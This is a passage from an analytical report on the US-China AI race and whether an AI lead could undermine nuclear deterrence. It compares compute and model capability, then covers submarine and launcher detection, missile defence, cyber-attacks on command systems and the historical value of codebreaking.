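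That ratio can also be expressed as a time lag. The record for the largest AI data centre was about 80,000 H100s in August 2024 and has doubled every seven months since, according to Epoch AI. Horinger reached 80,000 two years later, in August 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that it will reach only 141,000 by early 2028.

### Scores and lags

China is much closer to the frontier in AI models than in data centres. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. At the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the nine-point gap equalled seven or eight months of progress. However, the error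 range for Qwen3-Max's score is 140 to 153.

In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI used nine tests, including two that developers could not have seen in advance. Those two make its estimate more reliable than public rankings, because developers can train a model to do well on a published test.

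Other comparisons make the gap look nearly closed. Bloomberg Intelligence, quoted in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), measured a performance gap of 6 per cent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state-owned China Daily, put it at around 3 per cent. Such gaps shrink as both sides approach a test's maximum score. If one model gets 97 per cent of answers right and another gets 94, they are three points apart, but the second makes twice as many mistakes.

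The size of the American lead depends heavily on the test used, as the Chinese model Kimi K3 shows. When Moonshot released it in July 2026, it beat the leading American models at designing the visible parts of websites and apps, and Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had "all but erased" the American lead. A week later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American governments' testing institutes, found it significantly weaker than the leading American models at cyber-attack. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reported that its overall score was 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models. The cyber-attack test is more relevant to a power gap between states.

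The lag also shrinks when a Chinese company releases a model and grows when an American one does. In November 2026, Wang put it at six to nine months. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could reach nine months as the United States tightened its restrictions.

### Electricity, factories and adoption

China's clearest advantage is electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast expansion of supply that could help China narrow the gap with the United States. China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, though much of it was wind and solar, which generate power only part of the time. By comparison, the world's AI data centres have a total power capacity of 29.6 gigawatts, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as reported by The Next Web (2026).

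China's plentiful power partly makes up for its inefficient chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that Colossus 2 gets about two and a half times as much computing out of each megawatt as Horinger does. But Huawei has been unable to make enough chips, and for now China is shorter of chips than of power.

China also leads in industrial robots, AI patents and research publications, according to the Stanford figures in Business Today (2026), while American developers produced 50 major models in 2025 to China's 30. Patent counts are a weak measure of quality. China's lead in robots is better evidence of the manufacturing capacity an AI power would need.

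Adoption is the hardest scale to measure. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that limited computing power and Beijing's priorities both push Chinese developers toward goals other than the frontier, which gives them reason to focus on adoption. Low prices also help, and CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper to use than the most cost-competitive American model on five of seven tests. Zhou (2026), in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, reads an American survey as evidence of Chinese strength in applying AI to the physical world. If Ding is right that great powers rise by spreading technology through their economies, these advantages could matter more than an eight-month lead at the frontier. None of these sources measures how well either country's armed forces use AI.

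### What a lag in months is worth

If the leader's models improve by *r* points a year and the follower is *L* years behind on the same path, the capability gap is *r* × *L* points. At 14 points a year, an eight-month lag produces a gap of about nine points, slightly more than the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A gap that size could give a state a useful advantage, but hardly a decisive one.

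The same lag is worth far more if progress accelerates. Suppose the pace starts at *r*₀ and doubles every *D* years. Once the acceleration has lasted longer than the lag, the gap after *t* years is

gap = (*r*₀*D* / ln 2) × 2^(*t*/*D*) × (1 − 2^(−*L*/*D*))

The table applies this to a pace that doubles every six months, as an illustration rather than a forecast. In the last two columns, the leader speeds up while the follower stays at 14 points a year.

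| | Gap with steady progress | Gap if both accelerate, 8 months apart | Gap if only the leader accelerates | Lag if only the leader accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 9 points | 9 points | 9 points | 8 months |
| After 1 year | 9 points | 24 points | 26 points | 9 months |
| After 2 years | 9 points | 97 points | 133 points | 15 months |

GPT-4, the best model of March 2023, scored about 48 points below Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record of 174 in November 2026. After two years of this acceleration, an eight-month lag would mean a gap of twice as many points. The lag in months would be a poor warning of this, because even a follower that did not speed up at all would be only 15 months behind.

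There is some evidence that AI progress is accelerating. The record on Epoch AI's index rose by about 20 points in the year to the end of 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro held it with 154 points, compared with the earlier pace of 14 points a year. But individual scores have margins of error of several points, and one fast year may not be the start of a trend. Growth in computing capacity has also slowed, from roughly sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold, which makes sustained acceleration harder.

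CFR warns that if AI can take over the work of improving AI, and development stays very expensive, the gap between the two AI powers, the United States and China, and everyone else could become too wide to close. The gap between the two countries could also become too wide to close if one of them automated this work well before the other. CFR thinks superintelligence could arrive within three to five years if models keep improving predictably with more data and computing power. Many leaders of AI companies expect this improvement to continue, but CFR notes that other researchers are more sceptical.

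### How a follower catches up

Military technology has become harder to copy. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), the political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli compare two attempts to match a rival's weapons. Before the First World War, Germany matched Britain's new battleships within a few years. China obtained a great deal of information about American stealth fighters through espionage but struggled for much longer to match them, especially their engines. Gilli and Gilli attribute the difference to the complexity of modern weapons, which require manufacturing experience that can't be learned from blueprints.

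A trained AI model is much easier to copy. It consists of numbers called weights, and a trillion of them stored at one byte each would fit on a portable drive. The copy works as well as the original on suitable chips. But the weights alone do not give a thief the skills to build the next model, so the thief would have to steal new weights every few months to keep up.

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to use. Epoch AI finds that the best of these models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, they currently do more to help third countries catch up than to help China.

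Chinese developers have relied more on distillation, training a model on another model's answers. They have also used smuggled Nvidia chips and rented others in data centres abroad. In November 2026 the US government and the American developers acted against all three practices at once, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. It is too early to know how well this will work.

Hiring probably widens the lead at present, though it could close it. China trains nearly half of the world's top AI researchers, according to CFR, and Wang writes that many go to American companies for the pay and computing power.

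Domestic chips would be the most secure way to catch up, but Gilli and Gilli's argument applies fully to them. Huawei's best chip of 2025 contained processors from Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that supply a processor with data. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China's entire usable supply that year, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

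The American lead in computing depends heavily on export controls, which a president can loosen. In December 2025 Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, then its second most powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

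A developer can widen its lead by keeping its best model private, since nobody can distil a model they cannot use. American companies already have stronger models than the ones they sell, so public comparisons may understate their lead. But withholding models reduces the revenue these companies need to buy chips.

### Bipolarity or a commanding lead

Kahl expects neither the United States nor China to win outright. He predicts "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which the United States leads in the most advanced models and the services built on them, while China spreads cheaper models around the world and puts AI into machines and factories. He argues that a lead in one area does not automatically bring a lead in the others. He already finds little difference between the two countries' best models for everyday work such as translation and routine programming.

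The AI developer Anthropic argued in May 2026 that the United States and other democracies could still have a commanding lead by 2028, but only if they tightened controls on chips, disrupted distillation and adopted AI faster. Otherwise, it expects China to be competitive close to the frontier. Anthropic would gain commercially from weaker Chinese competition, but the chip figures support part of its argument, since the gap in computing power is likely to grow if the controls hold.

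The record since 2023 supports Kahl. A large advantage in computing has so far given the United States an average lead of only seven months. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) helps reconcile the two positions. It was too quick to expect Chinese models to draw level in 2025, but it argued that total computing power matters more than the comparison between the best models. A country that could run seven times as many copies of an equally good model would still have a large advantage. That advantage grows as AI takes over more work, and it would matter most if AI were doing the research. Kahl's reading therefore fits steady progress, but a commanding lead becomes much more plausible if progress accelerates while China remains short of chips.

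### Companies hold the lead

The leading American models belong to companies, chiefly Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, not to the US government. Five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Four of the largest planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, Brookings reports, while Alibaba planned to spend just over $53 billion across three years. The US government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year.

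The American government can't simply add these resources to its own power. The companies compete with one another, and customers worldwide use much of their computing capacity. The companies may also object to particular military uses. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, although American forces were using Anthropic's Claude model in operations against Iran. Chinese companies also have their own interests, but CFR has little doubt that the Communist Party is in command, and it considers this stable relationship one of China's advantages.

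## Whether an AI lead could cancel nuclear deterrence

A state that can destroy some of the leader's cities keeps its independence, however far it falls behind in wealth, chips or conventional weapons. Nuclear deterrence is therefore the hardest obstacle to turning an AI lead into a decisive advantage. To overcome it, the leader would have to take away its rivals' second strike, their ability to retaliate after an attack. It could try to destroy their weapons on the ground and at sea, block their launch orders, or shoot down whatever they fired.

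### Fearon's argument

James Fearon argues in his chapter of the 2025 volume by Kreps and colleagues that deterrence would survive an AI lead. He starts from the strategist Thomas Schelling's observation that nuclear weapons let a state devastate an enemy's population without first defeating its army. If the state has taken care to protect its weapons, the enemy cannot reliably defend against them or destroy them in advance.

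Fearon's main example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and about 7 per cent of the population of the United States. Before 1945, a state that weak would have needed a great power as an ally to survive an attack by a determined major power. Fearon thinks North Korea's own nuclear weapons now make it quite secure against invasion. They may not be the only reason, since nobody invaded between 1953 and its first nuclear test in 2006 either, and its conventional missiles already threatened Seoul. Still, the United States has not been able to make Kim Jong Un give up his nuclear weapons, despite having thousands more warheads and a far larger economy. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy put the combined American and South Korean economies at 1,000 times the size of North Korea's.

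Fearon compares war between states without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skilful side can win even if it cares less about the result. A confrontation between nuclear states is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war or, in the extreme, by using a few nuclear weapons, and a side that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid. The outcome then depends at least as much on how much each side cares about the result as on its military strength. An AI lead would make a state much stronger militarily but no more willing to lose a city.

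Nuclear deterrence protects only what a state would risk nuclear war to keep. Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. They expect an AI superpower to win proxy wars even if every rival keeps its arsenal. If the United States lost the AI race, it would lose the power to police the globe but could still defend its own territory.

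Fearon also objects to arguments that assume AI could do anything the laws of physics allow. He thinks some limits would apply to any intelligence. If a general chooses between two lines of attack by tossing a coin in private, nobody outside the room can predict the choice, because they lack the information. No system can exactly predict the outcomes of very complex processes either, such as whether two countries will be at war in a given year. The outcome of a disarming strike would be similarly hard to predict, because thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right together on the first attempt, without a realistic rehearsal. People with conflicting aims would also still have to agree on how to build and use any weapon that AI designed. Fearon concedes that AI capable of controlling people's minds would overcome these obstacles, but doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the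 world's five biggest problems.

The limits he describes apply more convincingly to predicting plans than to finding locations. A submarine captain who sets his course by rolling dice makes his plans unpredictable, but a good enough sensor could find the submarine without predicting its course. Much therefore depends on how well the leader could locate its rival's weapons, and on how close to perfect its attack would have to be.

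### How many weapons would survive

Suppose a rival has 200 nuclear weapons, and an attack destroys each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. On average, 200 × (1 − *p*) weapons survive, and the chance that none survive is *p*^200. If *p* is 0.95, which would be extraordinary for any military operation, ten weapons survive on average and the chance of destroying them all is about 1 in 28,500. If *p* is 0.999, that chance is about 82 per cent. For a 99 per cent chance of destroying them all, each weapon's chance of surviving could be no more than about 1 in 20,000.

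| Attack on 200 weapons | Average number surviving | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 for each weapon, independently | 10 | 1 in 28,500 |
| 0.99 for each weapon, independently | 2 | 13% |
| 0.999 for each weapon, independently | 0.2 | 82% |
| 0.95 for each of ten submarines carrying 20 weapons | 10 | 60% |
| 0.999, but with a 10% chance of a shared fault that spares half the weapons | About 10 | 74% |

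The last two rows drop the unrealistic assumption of independence. Weapons on the same submarine survive or sink together. If the 200 weapons are on ten submarines, the attacker needs only ten successes, so its chance of destroying everything rises to 60 per cent. But when it fails, at least 20 weapons survive.

Shared faults have the opposite effect on an attack that looks nearly perfect. For example, the attacker might use one AI system to identify every target, and the rival might have found a way to fool it. In the bottom row, the attack has a 0.999 chance of destroying each target nine times out of ten, but the tenth time half the arsenal survives. That tenth case accounts for almost all of the rise in the average number of survivors, from 0.2 to about ten. An attacker could run tests to measure the rate of ordinary failures, such as a missile that doesn't start, but it could not easily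 measure the chance of a shared fault, because that depends on what the rival has hidden.

Strategists disagree about whether an attacker would have to destroy every enemy nuclear weapon. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that retaliation with even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would do too much damage for the attacker to call the result a victory. US policy has long followed another view, known as damage limitation, in which losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Engineers cannot determine how much harm would amount to what Patell and Guest call an unacceptable disaster, and a leader might set that threshold differently during a war.

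### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar and most light, and modern nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other underwater. AI might help find them by combining faint signals that reveal little on their own, including sounds, disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field and the slight wake that a moving submarine may leave on the surface. Underwater drones could then follow any submarines detected.

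An attacker would have to track a submarine continuously, because an hour after a satellite spots one moving at five knots, it could be anywhere within about 270 square kilometres, and after six hours, within 9,700. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) suggests using satellites with lasers, which it says could detect even a stationary submarine down to 200 metres in clear weather. That seems optimistic, because aircraft that survey the seabed by laser rarely measure depths beyond about 70 metres, even in very clear water.

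The rival could jam or sabotage sensors, or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China can also protect their submarines by keeping them close to home. Fearon repeats a suggestion that states could put missile submarines in large lakes such as Baikal, beyond the reach of an enemy navy.

Tom Stefanick, whose analysis Winter-Levy cites, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) finds that, for now, physics makes submarines hard to detect. But such forecasts have limits. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was surprisingly good at tracking Soviet submarines. They were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic, and the Soviet Union was slow to adapt. Winter-Levy thinks the US Navy never tracked them well enough for a disarming strike.

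AI has a better chance against mobile launchers, the large trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles. Satellites already collect more images than analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so developers have pictures to train a recognition system on. Such a system could greatly reduce the area an attacker had to search and bombard. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies in which military researchers worry about this possibility. Their concern does not show that the United States can find the launchers this way.

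Truck-mounted missile launchers are also cheap to hide. Crews can park in tunnels, move at night or under cloud, cover stretches of road with netting, and send out decoys. In a crisis, Russia or China could also blind surveillance satellites. None of this requires AI as good as the leader's. The launchers are most vulnerable in peacetime, when both countries keep most of them in garrisons at known locations. Keeping more of them on the road would solve that problem but make accidents more likely.

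### Missile defence

A defence against long-range missiles has less than 30 minutes to detect them and to track and hit warheads moving at 20 times the speed of sound. The United States has 44 interceptors for this purpose, each with a success rate of about 55 per cent, according to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* If it fired four at each warhead and their misses were independent, it would have a 96 per cent chance of stopping each one. It could do this for 11 warheads, with a 63 per cent chance of stopping them all.

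AI could help missile defenses predict trajectories and tell warheads from decoys. But developers would need reliable data on the rival's decoys to train the AI, and the rival could deliberately mislead them in its missile tests. Decoys also usually cost much less than interceptors.

Interceptors in orbit could hit a missile while its engine is still burning, before it releases any decoys. But satellites circle the whole Earth, so only a few would be near the launch site in the few minutes available. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on an AI forum, estimates that reliably destroying one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 interceptors. Pimpale imagines a constellation of about 100,000. At 1,600 per missile, that would stop about 60 missiles launched together from the same area, and far fewer if they were faster modern missiles.

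Even an enormous constellation of orbital interceptors could not stop a full Russian attack, but it might stop the few missiles left after a first strike. If the strike destroyed 95 per cent of 200 weapons and the defence stopped 90 per cent of the rest, one weapon would get through on average. The chance that none did would be 37 per cent, compared with 1 in 28,500 without the defence. Both figures assume that failures are independent. A surviving submarine would fire all its missiles from one place within minutes, and such a salvo is the hardest for orbital interceptors to stop.

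The United States is already trying to build a missile shield called Golden Dome. Its space-based part would need a constellation of thousands of interceptors, which does not yet exist, according to Scoles (2026) in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*. The shield has a narrower purpose than stopping Russia's whole arsenal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Lamb and Grego (2026) reject both its technology and its cost as unworkable in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*. Winter-Levy cites a possible cost of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might block North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

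Even a perfect missile shield would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles, partly because it worries about American defences. Fearon adds that a desperate state might smuggle small nuclear devices into the United States and hide them there, just as smugglers bring in large amounts of drugs despite great efforts to stop them. AI might improve border searches and port defences too, but the leading state would have to be sure it had missed nothing.

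### Interference with command systems

A cyber-attack on warning and communication systems is the most plausible way for AI to weaken deterrence quickly, because AI is already good at finding flaws in software. If a rival's leaders could not send the order to fire, the attacker would not need to find every weapon at once. Even an hour's delay could give the attacker time to hunt for the remaining weapons.

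Governments know this and have built in a lot of redundancy. The American system has more than 150 components, some of them decades old, and isolates the most important networks from the internet. Some countries have command bunkers 700 metres underground. Even cutting off the leadership might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that their commanders open if they conclude the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch authority if a strike killed its leaders.

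Outsiders know least about this route, because states keep both the flaws and the repairs secret. The attacker would not know much more. It could not test its malware on the real network, since the rival might mistake the test for the start of a war, and a copy of the network would be only as accurate as the attacker's intelligence. Goldstein and Salib expect frightened states to respond to this threat by giving more people launch authority or building systems that fire automatically, and either change would make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

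### Geist on deception and sensor fusion

The RAND researcher Edward Geist has a more general reason for doubting that AI will expose hidden weapons. Lin (2025), *More Data Is Not the Answer*, reviews Geist's 2023 book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. Geist argues that more sensors will not produce a complete picture, no matter how powerful the computer that combines their data, because some of the data will be wrong. To know which reports to ignore, an analyst needs a theory of how the enemy is cheating, and can't get one from the data alone.

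He also argues that combining the data, known as sensor fusion, can take more computation than any machine could finish in time. If two sensors each detect 20 objects, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to match one sensor's list to the other's. Good algorithms find the best match between two lists without trying every possibility, but no known algorithm is fast in every case for three or more lists, and each further sensor adds another list.

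Lin notes that this result applies to the worst case. Real situations may be much easier, and an approximate answer is often good enough. Air traffic controllers and navies, for example, track large numbers of objects every day. The mathematics therefore does not prove that a disarming strike is impossible, but a defender can use decoys and false signals to push an ordinary tracking problem towards the worst case.

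Geist expects AI to be particularly useful for this kind of deception. A state hiding its submarines knows them well and can test a disguise against its own sensors, while the attacker has to guess what disguises it will meet. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* suggests using a fleet of underwater drones that adjust their noise to imitate a missile submarine. If AI mainly improves deception, a state with even a modest AI industry could protect its deterrent against a much stronger rival.

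### The case that AI could outpace the countermeasures

Pimpale accepts that a disarming strike is not feasible today, but attributes this to cost. He compares the cost of adding a weapon with the cost of neutralising it. In his illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender cannot keep up. If AI did most of the design, testing and paperwork and cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000, the leader could afford to outbuild its rival. Cheaper satellites would help it find submarines and launchers. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make a government more willing to consider an attack.

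He expects this to become possible by the mid-2030s, and estimates that the leader would need two to five years to build the systems once its AI was far enough ahead. His assumptions about AI look cautious, because he expects models to complete multi-day tasks on their own in the early 2030s and the best ones are already close to that.

The assumptions about cost are weaker. Pimpale forecasts that AI will make military hardware about ten times cheaper, but his example requires an interceptor that is a hundred times cheaper. A tenfold fall would only bring its price down to $1 million, the same as the missile's. He bases the forecast partly on the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and administration make up roughly half to two thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work at no cost, the companies' total costs would still be a third to a half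 of their present level. To reach a tenth, they would also have to cut production costs, including materials, welding and launches, by about 70 to 80 per cent.

Pimpale replies that component prices also include a lot of research costs. A device that satellites use to find their orientation can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost a few thousand. That is fair, but he says his forecast needs no progress in robotics, and a tenfold fall in cost would probably require it. Cheap rockets would not be enough either, because the interceptors themselves drive the cost, according to analysts in *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (Albon, 2025).

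A rich leader might be able to pay anyway. At $10 million each, 100,000 interceptors would cost $1 trillion. Satellites in low orbit last only about five years, so replacing the interceptors would cost $200 billion a year. At $1 million each, the annual cost would be $20 billion, which the United States could afford now. But the rival could add missiles. If the leader needed 1,600 more interceptors for every extra missile, it would spend $1.6 billion to offset each one. Even if the missile cost $100 million, far more than Pimpale assumes, the leader would pay 16 times as much as its rival. The ratio would be better for the leader if its interceptors were faster or if the rival spread its launches over a wide area.

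A bigger problem for the argument is that the leader may not have enough time. China is about eight months behind the United States in AI, so unless the lead grew much longer, China would have equally good systems well before the leader finished building. Pimpale expects the leader to invent answers to countermeasures faster than its rival can devise them. But the leader would also have to test and manufacture those answers, and he concedes that even infinitely capable AI would have to wait for experiments. A rival that only needs tunnels and netting can respond without matching the leader's research.

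The rival would also see most of this coming, since nobody can hide 100,000 satellites, though a government might disguise their purpose. Winter-Levy identifies a more worrying exception, in which AI suddenly lets the leader make sense of data it already collects. The leader might then locate far more weapons without building anything, and its rivals might not notice. This could happen within months if AI improved very fast. But locating weapons is only part of a disarming strike, and the leader would have to trust the new system enough to risk its cities on it. According to Pimpale, a secret American study found in 1983 that a new missile might, on generous assumptions, be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos, but no president attempted such a strike.

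### What would have to be true together

To cancel deterrence, a state with an AI lead would have to locate nearly every enemy submarine and launcher at the same moment and tell them from decoys. It would have to destroy them before they fired, or block their launch for long enough, even where commanders already had the authority to fire. Its defences would have to stop almost every surviving weapon, whether it came by air, by sea or across a border. It would have to build all this before its rivals could hide more weapons, make more or improve their own AI. Finally, its government would have to be confident, without ever having tested the whole plan, that it had not missed a fault affecting several parts at once.

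A single major advance in AI could help meet several of these conditions, so they are more likely to be met together than if they were independent. But submarines and the need to be confident of success without a test would remain serious obstacles even if everything else became easy. The leader would also have to succeed against more than one country. If it had an 82 per cent chance of completely disarming Russia and the same, independent chance against China, its chance of disarming both would be about 67 per cent, and weapons that survived a failed attempt on either could still destroy the leader's cities.

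The conditions are much easier to meet against weaker states. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that the United States probably could not disarm China, which has its own AI industry and could use any delay to protect its weapons. Russia has a large and varied arsenal but very little AI, so its deterrent might protect it only temporarily. The smaller nuclear powers have fewer weapons and fewer ways to deliver them. North Korea, Fearon's best example of a weak state that nuclear weapons protect, could therefore be one of the first to lose that protection.

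## What past intelligence advantages were worth, and what AI could add

A state that cannot disarm its rivals may still gain a great deal by reading their messages. Governments have done this before, sometimes for decades, so there is a record of what it was worth.

### Allied codebreaking in the Second World War

The German armed forces enciphered much of their radio traffic with Enigma, a machine whose settings operators changed every day. Polish mathematicians first broke it in the 1930s and gave their methods to Britain and France just before the war. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read the German air force's main traffic almost continuously from May 1940, and naval messages from mid-1941. Allied commanders knew the resulting intelligence as Ultra.

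The Battle of the Atlantic is the closest thing to an experiment on what Ultra was worth. In the second half of 1941, the British Admiralty used decrypts to steer convoys around groups of U-boats, which the German naval historian Jürgen Rohwer estimated saved about 1.5 million tons of shipping. In February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats began using a modified cipher machine, and Bletchley could not read their messages again until December. U-boats sank about 6.3 million tons that year, nearly three times as much as in 1941. But the United States had also entered the war, and many of the ships sunk were unescorted off the American coast. German codebreakers were also reading the Allied convoy cipher. Sinkings were very high again in March 1943, even though Bletchley could read the U-boats' messages again. They fell for good only when more escorts, long-range aircraft and better radar helped the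 Allies sink about 40 U-boats in May.

Codebreaking had a clearer effect at Midway in June 1942. American codebreakers worked out where and roughly when the Japanese fleet would attack, so Admiral Nimitz had three aircraft carriers waiting. The Americans sank four Japanese carriers and lost one.

In May 1941, the British commander on Crete, Bernard Freyberg, knew the date and main landing sites of a German airborne attack and had about 40,000 troops against some 22,000, but he lost the island in less than two weeks. His men were short of radios, heavy weapons and air cover, and he seems to have misread a decrypt and expected a large landing from the sea. The military historian John Keegan used Crete in *Intelligence in War* (2003) to argue that foreknowledge does little for a force that cannot exploit it.

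Historians disagree about how much codebreaking shortened the Second World War. Harry Hinsley, a Bletchley veteran who became the official historian of British wartime intelligence, estimated that it did so by at least two years and probably four. Without Ultra, he argued, the Allies would have lost more ships, taken longer to clear North Africa, and been unable to invade France before 1946. But he accepted that nobody could say what the Soviet army or the atomic bomb would have done in the extra years. A four-year delay is hard to believe, because Soviet troops were already advancing into Poland in the summer of 1944 and the United States had atomic bombs a year later.

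Max Hastings is much more sceptical in *The Secret War* (2015). He guesses that one thousandth of 1 per cent of the secret material collected by all sides changed battlefield outcomes, though he thinks that fraction justified the effort. The two views are compatible, since a handful of messages can decide a battle such as Midway, but they show how uncertain the total value of the intelligence is, even with the archives open.

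### Crypto AG

In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments, for $5.75 million. They had the machines designed so that the US National Security Agency (NSA) could read the messages. The Germans sold their share in 1993, and the CIA kept the company until 2018. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed the operation in 2020, drawing on an internal CIA history.

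More than 120 countries bought the machines. In the 1980s, roughly 40 per cent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from these machines. During the Camp David peace talks of 1978, the NSA could monitor the Egyptian president's messages to Cairo. In the Falklands War of 1982, the United States passed decoded Argentine messages to Britain.

Iran also used the machines. After revolutionaries took American diplomats hostage in 1979, President Carter often asked the NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, how Iran's leaders were reacting to American messages. Inman recalled having an answer about 85 per cent of the time. Even so, Iran held 52 of the hostages for 444 days, and a military rescue attempt failed.

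The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG. The United States therefore learned the most about allies and weaker states, which were already far behind it, and much less about the two countries that could threaten its position.

### Why such advantages are hard to use

A government that acts on a secret may reveal that it knows the secret. Before attacking an enemy supply convoy, the British often sent an aircraft over it so that the crews would think the aircraft had found them and would not suspect their ciphers. President Reagan was less careful in 1986, when he publicly described messages linking Libya to the bombing of a West Berlin nightclub. Iran knew that Libya used Crypto machines and began to worry about its own.

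This trade-off can be written as a simple condition. Suppose that acting on a secret brings a benefit *B* but adds a probability *q* of losing the source. If the source is worth *v* a month and has a chance *h* of being lost each month anyway, it should last about 1/*h* months, so its remaining value is *v*/*h*. Acting is worthwhile if

*B* > *q* × *v* / *h*

If *q* is 20 per cent, the action has to be worth more than 20 months of ordinary intelligence when *h* is 1 per cent, but only more than one month when *h* is 20 per cent. The owner of a short-lived secret therefore has good reason to use it quickly.

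Targets also change their systems once someone warns them. In 1948 the Soviet Union replaced most of its important ciphers after William Weisband, a Soviet agent inside the US Army's codebreaking service, reported what the Americans could read. The United States lost access to most of the traffic it had been reading, less than a year before the first Soviet atomic test. But some targets ignore the warning. Iran arrested a Crypto salesman in 1992 and held him for nine months, but kept buying the company's machines.

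Even a lasting intelligence source does not provide the means to act on what it reveals. Freyberg lacked those means on Crete, as did Carter in Tehran.

### Making sense of what states already collect

AI could help most immediately with the backlog of material that nobody has time to read. On 10 September 2001 the NSA intercepted two Arabic messages hinting at a major event the next day, and translated them on 12 September. A language model could have translated them in seconds. But the messages named no place or target, so translating them sooner might not have stopped the attacks.

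Pruet and colleagues consider the broader possibility that AI will shorten how long states can keep secrets. They distinguish social secrets, such as what a cabinet said about its war plans, from technological secrets, which concern the physical world or mathematics. AI might infer social secrets from patterns of behaviour. Anne Neuberger, a former American deputy national security adviser, warned them that enemies could find US forces "because we have patterns in the way we do operations". AI might also work out technological secrets from first principles, without espionage.

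A state could do this in a small data centre that its rivals cannot see into. Crypto AG, by contrast, had to place its machines in foreign ministries around the world, where any suspicious engineer could examine them. The AI leader's secrets might become harder to detect while its rivals' became easier to uncover.

These are only possibilities. Pruet and colleagues interviewed 18 people, most of them former American officials, and none felt confident predicting the outcome. An inference about a cabinet meeting is also weaker evidence than a decrypted message, because the ministers may not have done what they usually do. One interviewee said that officials have a "visceral belief gap" about AI, not an "information gap". Leaders have ignored good intelligence before, as Stalin did when he dismissed repeated warnings of the German invasion in 1941.

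Pruet and colleagues add that better knowledge of a rival can make war less or more likely. It removes some unfounded fears, but it can also convince a government that it would win.

### Finding flaws in software

There is much firmer evidence that AI can break into computer networks, which gives access to files and plans that are never sent by radio. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the British government's hardest test so far, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's two newest models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. No model had completed the institute's earlier simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April.

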